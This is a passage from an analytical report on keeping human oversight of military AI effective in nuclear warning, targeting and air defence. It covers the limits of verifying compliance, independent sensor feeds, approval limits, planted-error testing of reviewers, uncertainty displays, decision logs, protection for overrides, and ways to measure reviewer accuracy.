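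Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus process, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s. This would let them write stricter rules, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons could stay out. Those countries do take part in the consensus process, where any one of them can block an agreement.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Older arms control agreements mostly limited things that outsiders could count. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in early 2026, capped missiles, bombers and warheads. Satellites and inspectors could help check the numbers. A promise of human control is harder to verify because it limits how people and software share a task, which satellites cannot observe.

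The Patriot air defense system shows why human control is difficult to verify. A battery has the same radar, launchers and crew in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode. An inspector could watch an operator approve a practice shot, and the crew could change the setting later that day. A software update could also remove a check from a thousand weapons without changing their appearance.

Response times provide limited evidence of human oversight. If a weapon fired half a second after a target appeared, no person could have examined the evidence about that target. But a slow response does not show that someone did, because a programmer can make a computer wait for a minute while the crew does nothing. Records of who approved each shot would help more than response times if inspectors could trust the state that kept them. They would still not show whether the person had independent information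 or was free to refuse.

States also have a sound reason for secrecy. An inspector who learned how a warning system distinguishes real attacks from false alarms would know how an attacker could fake an attack or avoid detection.

An unverifiable promise may still be worth having when a state already has its own reasons to keep it. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, and a country whose submarines would survive an attack gains little by removing people from the decision. States have a stronger temptation to cheat with conventional forces, because secretly cutting human review might help them win battles by acting faster. As in the second version of the game described earlier, a joint statement would help only if each government believed the other, and neither could tell from Bessent's three phrases what to look for.

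## Which measures would keep human oversight effective?

An armed force can test its own oversight by giving reviewers outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many they accept, which foreign inspectors cannot do. It can also change reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers need independent information, time, competence, authority and freedom from punishment, and each measure below supports at least one of these. Most of the evidence comes from airports, medicine and laboratory studies of students, because armed forces publish little about their own trials.

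### Information from outside the machine

The simplest way to give the reviewer independent information is to provide at least one source that the software has not processed, such as a direct radar feed or a recent satellite image. Direct sensor lines revealed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false. Such lines require the force to pay for duplicate equipment and for people who can read it.

Software that merges separate feeds into one picture can weaken oversight. The Arms Control Association quotes Shanahan's warning that such merging "may create false confidence" in what leaders see. A merged picture is quicker to read, but it can hide a disagreement between two sensors. Commanders can use it safely only if some officers still watch the separate feeds. A second AI model may not help either, because the model and the human reviewer may both rely on the same incorrect reference material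 (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*).

Adding a second reviewer has a similar weakness, because each may relax knowing the other is there. If one careful reviewer misses 20% of wrong outputs, two who are equally careful and work independently would both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes and misses half, both would miss 25% (0.5 × 0.5), which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

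Experiments on double checking have had mixed results. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, mapped the oversight of a hiring system and found a related risk, that each of two official overseers could assume the other was responsible. An armed force can reduce both problems by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and giving them different evidence. One reviewer might check whether the target is military while the other finds out who lives nearby.

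### More time

Nuclear decision-makers would gain the most time if their country gave up launch on warning, because they would no longer have to decide before incoming missiles land. However, the country would have to accept the possible loss of its silo-based missiles. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for moving away from plans for prompt retaliation.

Faster warning software has also been proposed as a way to give the president more time, for instance in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, reply that people would need time to check the AI's conclusion. If the software saved three minutes but checking its output took four, the president would lose a minute. This objection is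 strongest when checking means working out why an opaque program raised the alarm. It is weaker when people compare the alarm with radar data, which should take about as long whichever program raised it.

Commanders can give officers more time to review targets by limiting how many each officer may approve. With a limit of six an hour, an officer can spend an average of up to ten minutes on each approved target. Approving 500 targets a day at that rate would take only 11 officers working eight-hour shifts, though commanders would need an exception for targets about to move or attack.

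A limit also weakens the effect of quotas. Amoroso and colleagues quote an anonymous Israeli source who complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". However, extra time does not guarantee a better check. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which making people wait before they answered did not stop them from missing rare targets.

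### Practice with planted errors

People who rarely see a fault become worse at noticing one. Airports counter this by planting fake threats, which builds screeners' skills and keeps them alert. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes software that draws on tens of thousands of pictures to add images of bombs to X-rays of real carry-on bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was fake, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. The US Government Accountability Office withheld American screeners' scores, citing secrecy or doubts about the data, so outsiders cannot judge how well the programme works.

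Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told students afterwards where the T was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They reported a T that was not there in less than 2.2% of cases.

But later experiments in the same study suggested that the benefit came from expecting more targets and was mostly limited to the kinds of target the researchers had planted. Reviewers who practise on mislabelled tanks might therefore still miss a school that an old record lists as a barracks. Planted errors should copy the mistakes behind real accidents, including relying on outdated records and confusing someone with a militant of the same name.

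Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. In a laboratory version of breast screening, they compared pairs of readers with single readers who also saw planted tumours, keeping the workload equal. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the single readers found more of the real tumours than the pairs did but also raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling real tumours from false alarms. Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, so Chen and Howe could have missed a modest improvement, but they did not recommend a clinical trial.

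Reviewers also need to practise without the software. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors looking for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, doctors found a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall.

Gan and Gan also simulated an organisation that pays for human practice only while the practice is worth its cost. With a better automatic checker, staff and software together caught 99.3% of errors, up from 86.8% with a weaker one. But the organisation with the better checker stopped routine practice, and when the checker failed, its staff at first caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weaker checker. These figures come from a model, but they show how a sensible saving on practice can remove the human backup for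 the software.

Reactor operators at American nuclear power plants must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An armed force could likewise require each reviewer to assess a set number of targets without software. This practice would have to begin before a failure, because skill could keep falling until retraining took effect. If a team lost 10% of its remaining skill each month and retraining took four months to have any effect, the team would need to start with about 52% more skill than the minimum.

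### Displays that show uncertainty

Showing a system's uncertainty helps reviewers judge how far to trust an output, which is part of competence. For example, a reviewer who sees "tank, 62%" has more information than one who sees a yellow box. Showing uncertainty also requires little beyond the reviewer's attention.

A confidence percentage is useful only if it is accurate. A force can check its targeting software by examining 1,000 objects that the software labelled with 90% confidence and seeing whether about 900 labels were right. Nobody can do the same for nuclear warning, because there has never been a real attack to include in the count. A warning display would be more useful if it instead showed which sensors have detected something, which have not, and which could not have done so yet.

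A precise-looking number can also mislead. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where analysts, former military advisers and others worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants worried that leaders would treat an AI's likelihood estimates as objective truth, and noted that clear graphs made its output seem more credible. They also tended to accept output that matched their views and set aside output that did not. The workshop identifies a plausible danger, but it was not a controlled experiment and does not show how common that danger is.

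### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

When only a refusal requires an explanation, as in Hegseth's counter-drone memo, approval becomes the easier choice. Requiring a reason for approvals as well makes it easier for reviewers to refuse. The recorded reasons also help investigators find out later what the reviewer knew.

Annett and Giordano propose decision logs that auditors can examine, and Gaube and colleagues include a written rationale in their oversight template. Neither proposal includes a test of whether the records improve decisions. The likely failure is that people paste the same sentence into every entry. A better form would ask for a fact not on the software's screen, such as the date of the newest image the reviewer looked at.

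If each entry took a minute, 500 targets would take a little over eight hours of staff time, or about one officer's shift. In a warning centre even a minute is too long, as Petrov found when he could not keep his log. Equipment there should record calls and screens automatically, so officers can write down their reasons afterwards.

### Protection for good-faith overrides

Amoroso and colleagues cite an argument that an operator who overrides a machine will personally take the blame if the decision goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the machine. In the penalty formula, this raises the penalty for rejecting the machine's output. A rule would lower that penalty if it barred punishment for any override that was reasonable given what the operator knew at the time. Someone outside the operator's chain of command should decide whether the override was reasonable.

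A rule that protects reviewers from punishment for overriding a system should also cover accepting its recommendations, or reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting everything. It should not cover recklessness or deliberate disobedience. The main drawback is that some careless people would still escape punishment. American aviation's reporting system is an encouraging precedent, but it protects people who report mistakes, and no armed force has published a comparison of overrides with and without such protection.

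Protecting analysts from punishment for doubting a target is of little use unless they also have the power to pause the strike. Some participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought it became socially difficult to object once a group had settled on an interpretation. A procedure could make objecting part of the job by requiring one named person to present the case against the alarm or the target before anyone decides, though on a nuclear timetable that person might have only 30 seconds.

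### How to measure whether oversight works

The basic method is to mix outputs with known answers into a reviewer's work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), on checking AI in science, and Gan and Gan describe versions of it. For targeting, the steps would be:

1. Independent specialists establish the right answer for a set of cases without using the software.
2. They keep some cases unchanged and put one known error into each of the others.
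3. Reviewers assess the cases under normal workloads, without knowing which contain errors.
4. The specialists count wrong acceptances (errors that reviewers approved) and wrong rejections (correct outputs that they refused).
5. Reviewers repeat the test on new cases with the software switched off.

Counting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections is necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything makes no wrong acceptances. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of correct outputs. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. A force that planted only obvious errors would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

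Researchers often combine the two rates into a single measure of skill:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The experts in *EduPanel* score −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.13, while guessing would score 0. A team that caught 60% of errors and rejected 19% of correct outputs would also score 1.13, because it would reject more outputs without being any better at telling errors from correct outputs. Rejecting more outputs can still help, for instance when the software fails. In Gan and Gan's simulation, letting wrong rejections rise from 5% to 20% raised the share of errors that the least practised staff caught from 21.5% to 50.6%.

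Gan and Gan calculate that a small test, with 100 errors and 100 correct cases, can distinguish a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90%, but cannot reliably detect a gradual loss of skill. The Arms Control Association wants independent audits of AI in nuclear operations. Outsiders should also run these tests, because a unit that writes its own test can make it easy.

#### What a 2% override rate can mean

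Armed forces could more easily publish an override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, but the rate alone is almost useless for judging the quality of review. Two units that each reject 20 of 1,000 outputs have the same rate, even if one reviews them much more carefully.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Outputs that were wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18 | 18 |
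| Correct outputs rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 2 | 182 |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 90% | 9% |

Suppose Unit A has excellent software and careful reviewers, while Unit B has poor software and reviewers who approve nearly everything. Each commander would see 20 rejections, and even a later investigation of them would find 18 good decisions in each unit.

Specialists can tell the two units apart by planting errors in their work. If they add 100 to each unit's work, Unit A should catch about 90 and Unit B about 9. Each unit caught 18 real errors, so dividing 18 by its catch rate estimates the total: 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 in Unit A and 18 ÷ 0.09 = 200 in Unit B. The estimate for Unit B is rough, because a unit that catches 9 of 100 planted errors could have a true catch rate of about 5% to 16%, which implies between 110 and 360 real errors. It also assumes that the planted errors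 are as hard to spot as the real ones. Even so, it would show that Unit B has a serious problem.

### When a safeguard causes harm

Errors planted as tests can lead to real military action. In 1979, fighters took off after test data appeared on NORAD's live displays. The result could be worse if someone bombed a planted target. Tests should run on separate computers where possible, and software should block any planted target from reaching a weapon.

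Frequent drills could also teach nuclear warning officers a dangerous habit. If they faced 12 unannounced drills and one genuine malfunction a year, they might learn to wait for someone to say it was a drill, even during a real attack. Airport screeners, by contrast, can safely treat every planted bomb as real, because the worst result is usually a delayed bag. Nuclear officers should therefore practise in simulators, with scenarios that include both real attacks and false alarms. Shanahan considers such exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a crisis.

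Delay is the more serious objection in missile defence. Suppose a battery faces 100 missiles, and the delay from an extra check lets five of them through. If each kills four people, the check causes 20 deaths. If it also stops the battery from shooting down two friendly jets with two airmen each, it saves four lives. In a week with one missile and thousands of friendly flights, the same check would probably prevent more deaths than it causes. Commanders should therefore adjust the amount of checking to the threat and make sure every crew knows when the required checks change.

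### Which measures suit which job?

| Measure | Nuclear warning | Targeting | Engagements lasting seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Separate lines from different sensors | Recent images and reviewers with different evidence | Only if it is already in front of the operator |
| More time | End launch on warning | Limit approvals per hour | Cannot work |
| Planted errors | In simulators | In routine work, with a block before any weapon | In simulators |
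| Uncertainty on displays | Show which sensors agree | Show tested error rates and the age of the data | One clear cue at most |
| Recorded reasons | Automatic recording, written up afterwards | Before each decision | Automatic recording only |
| Protection for overrides | Useful | Useful | Useful only if the operator has time to object |

Oversight of targeting has the most room for improvement, because commanders usually control the pace and can test reviewers on many cases. For nuclear warning, separate sensors and more time to decide should come first, because real alarms are too rare for anyone to tell from them whether training or displays have worked.

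When an engagement lasts seconds, people must do most of the oversight beforehand. At the highest level of autonomy, Annett and Giordano rely on testing before deployment and limits set in doctrine, because nobody can supervise the action. For an air-defence battery, those limits could include where and when crews may use automatic mode, and a requirement that friendly aircraft test their identification equipment before they return. Commanders could also require anyone who orders a launcher readied to state the battery's current mode. That would take a second or two, and it might have prevented the launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003.
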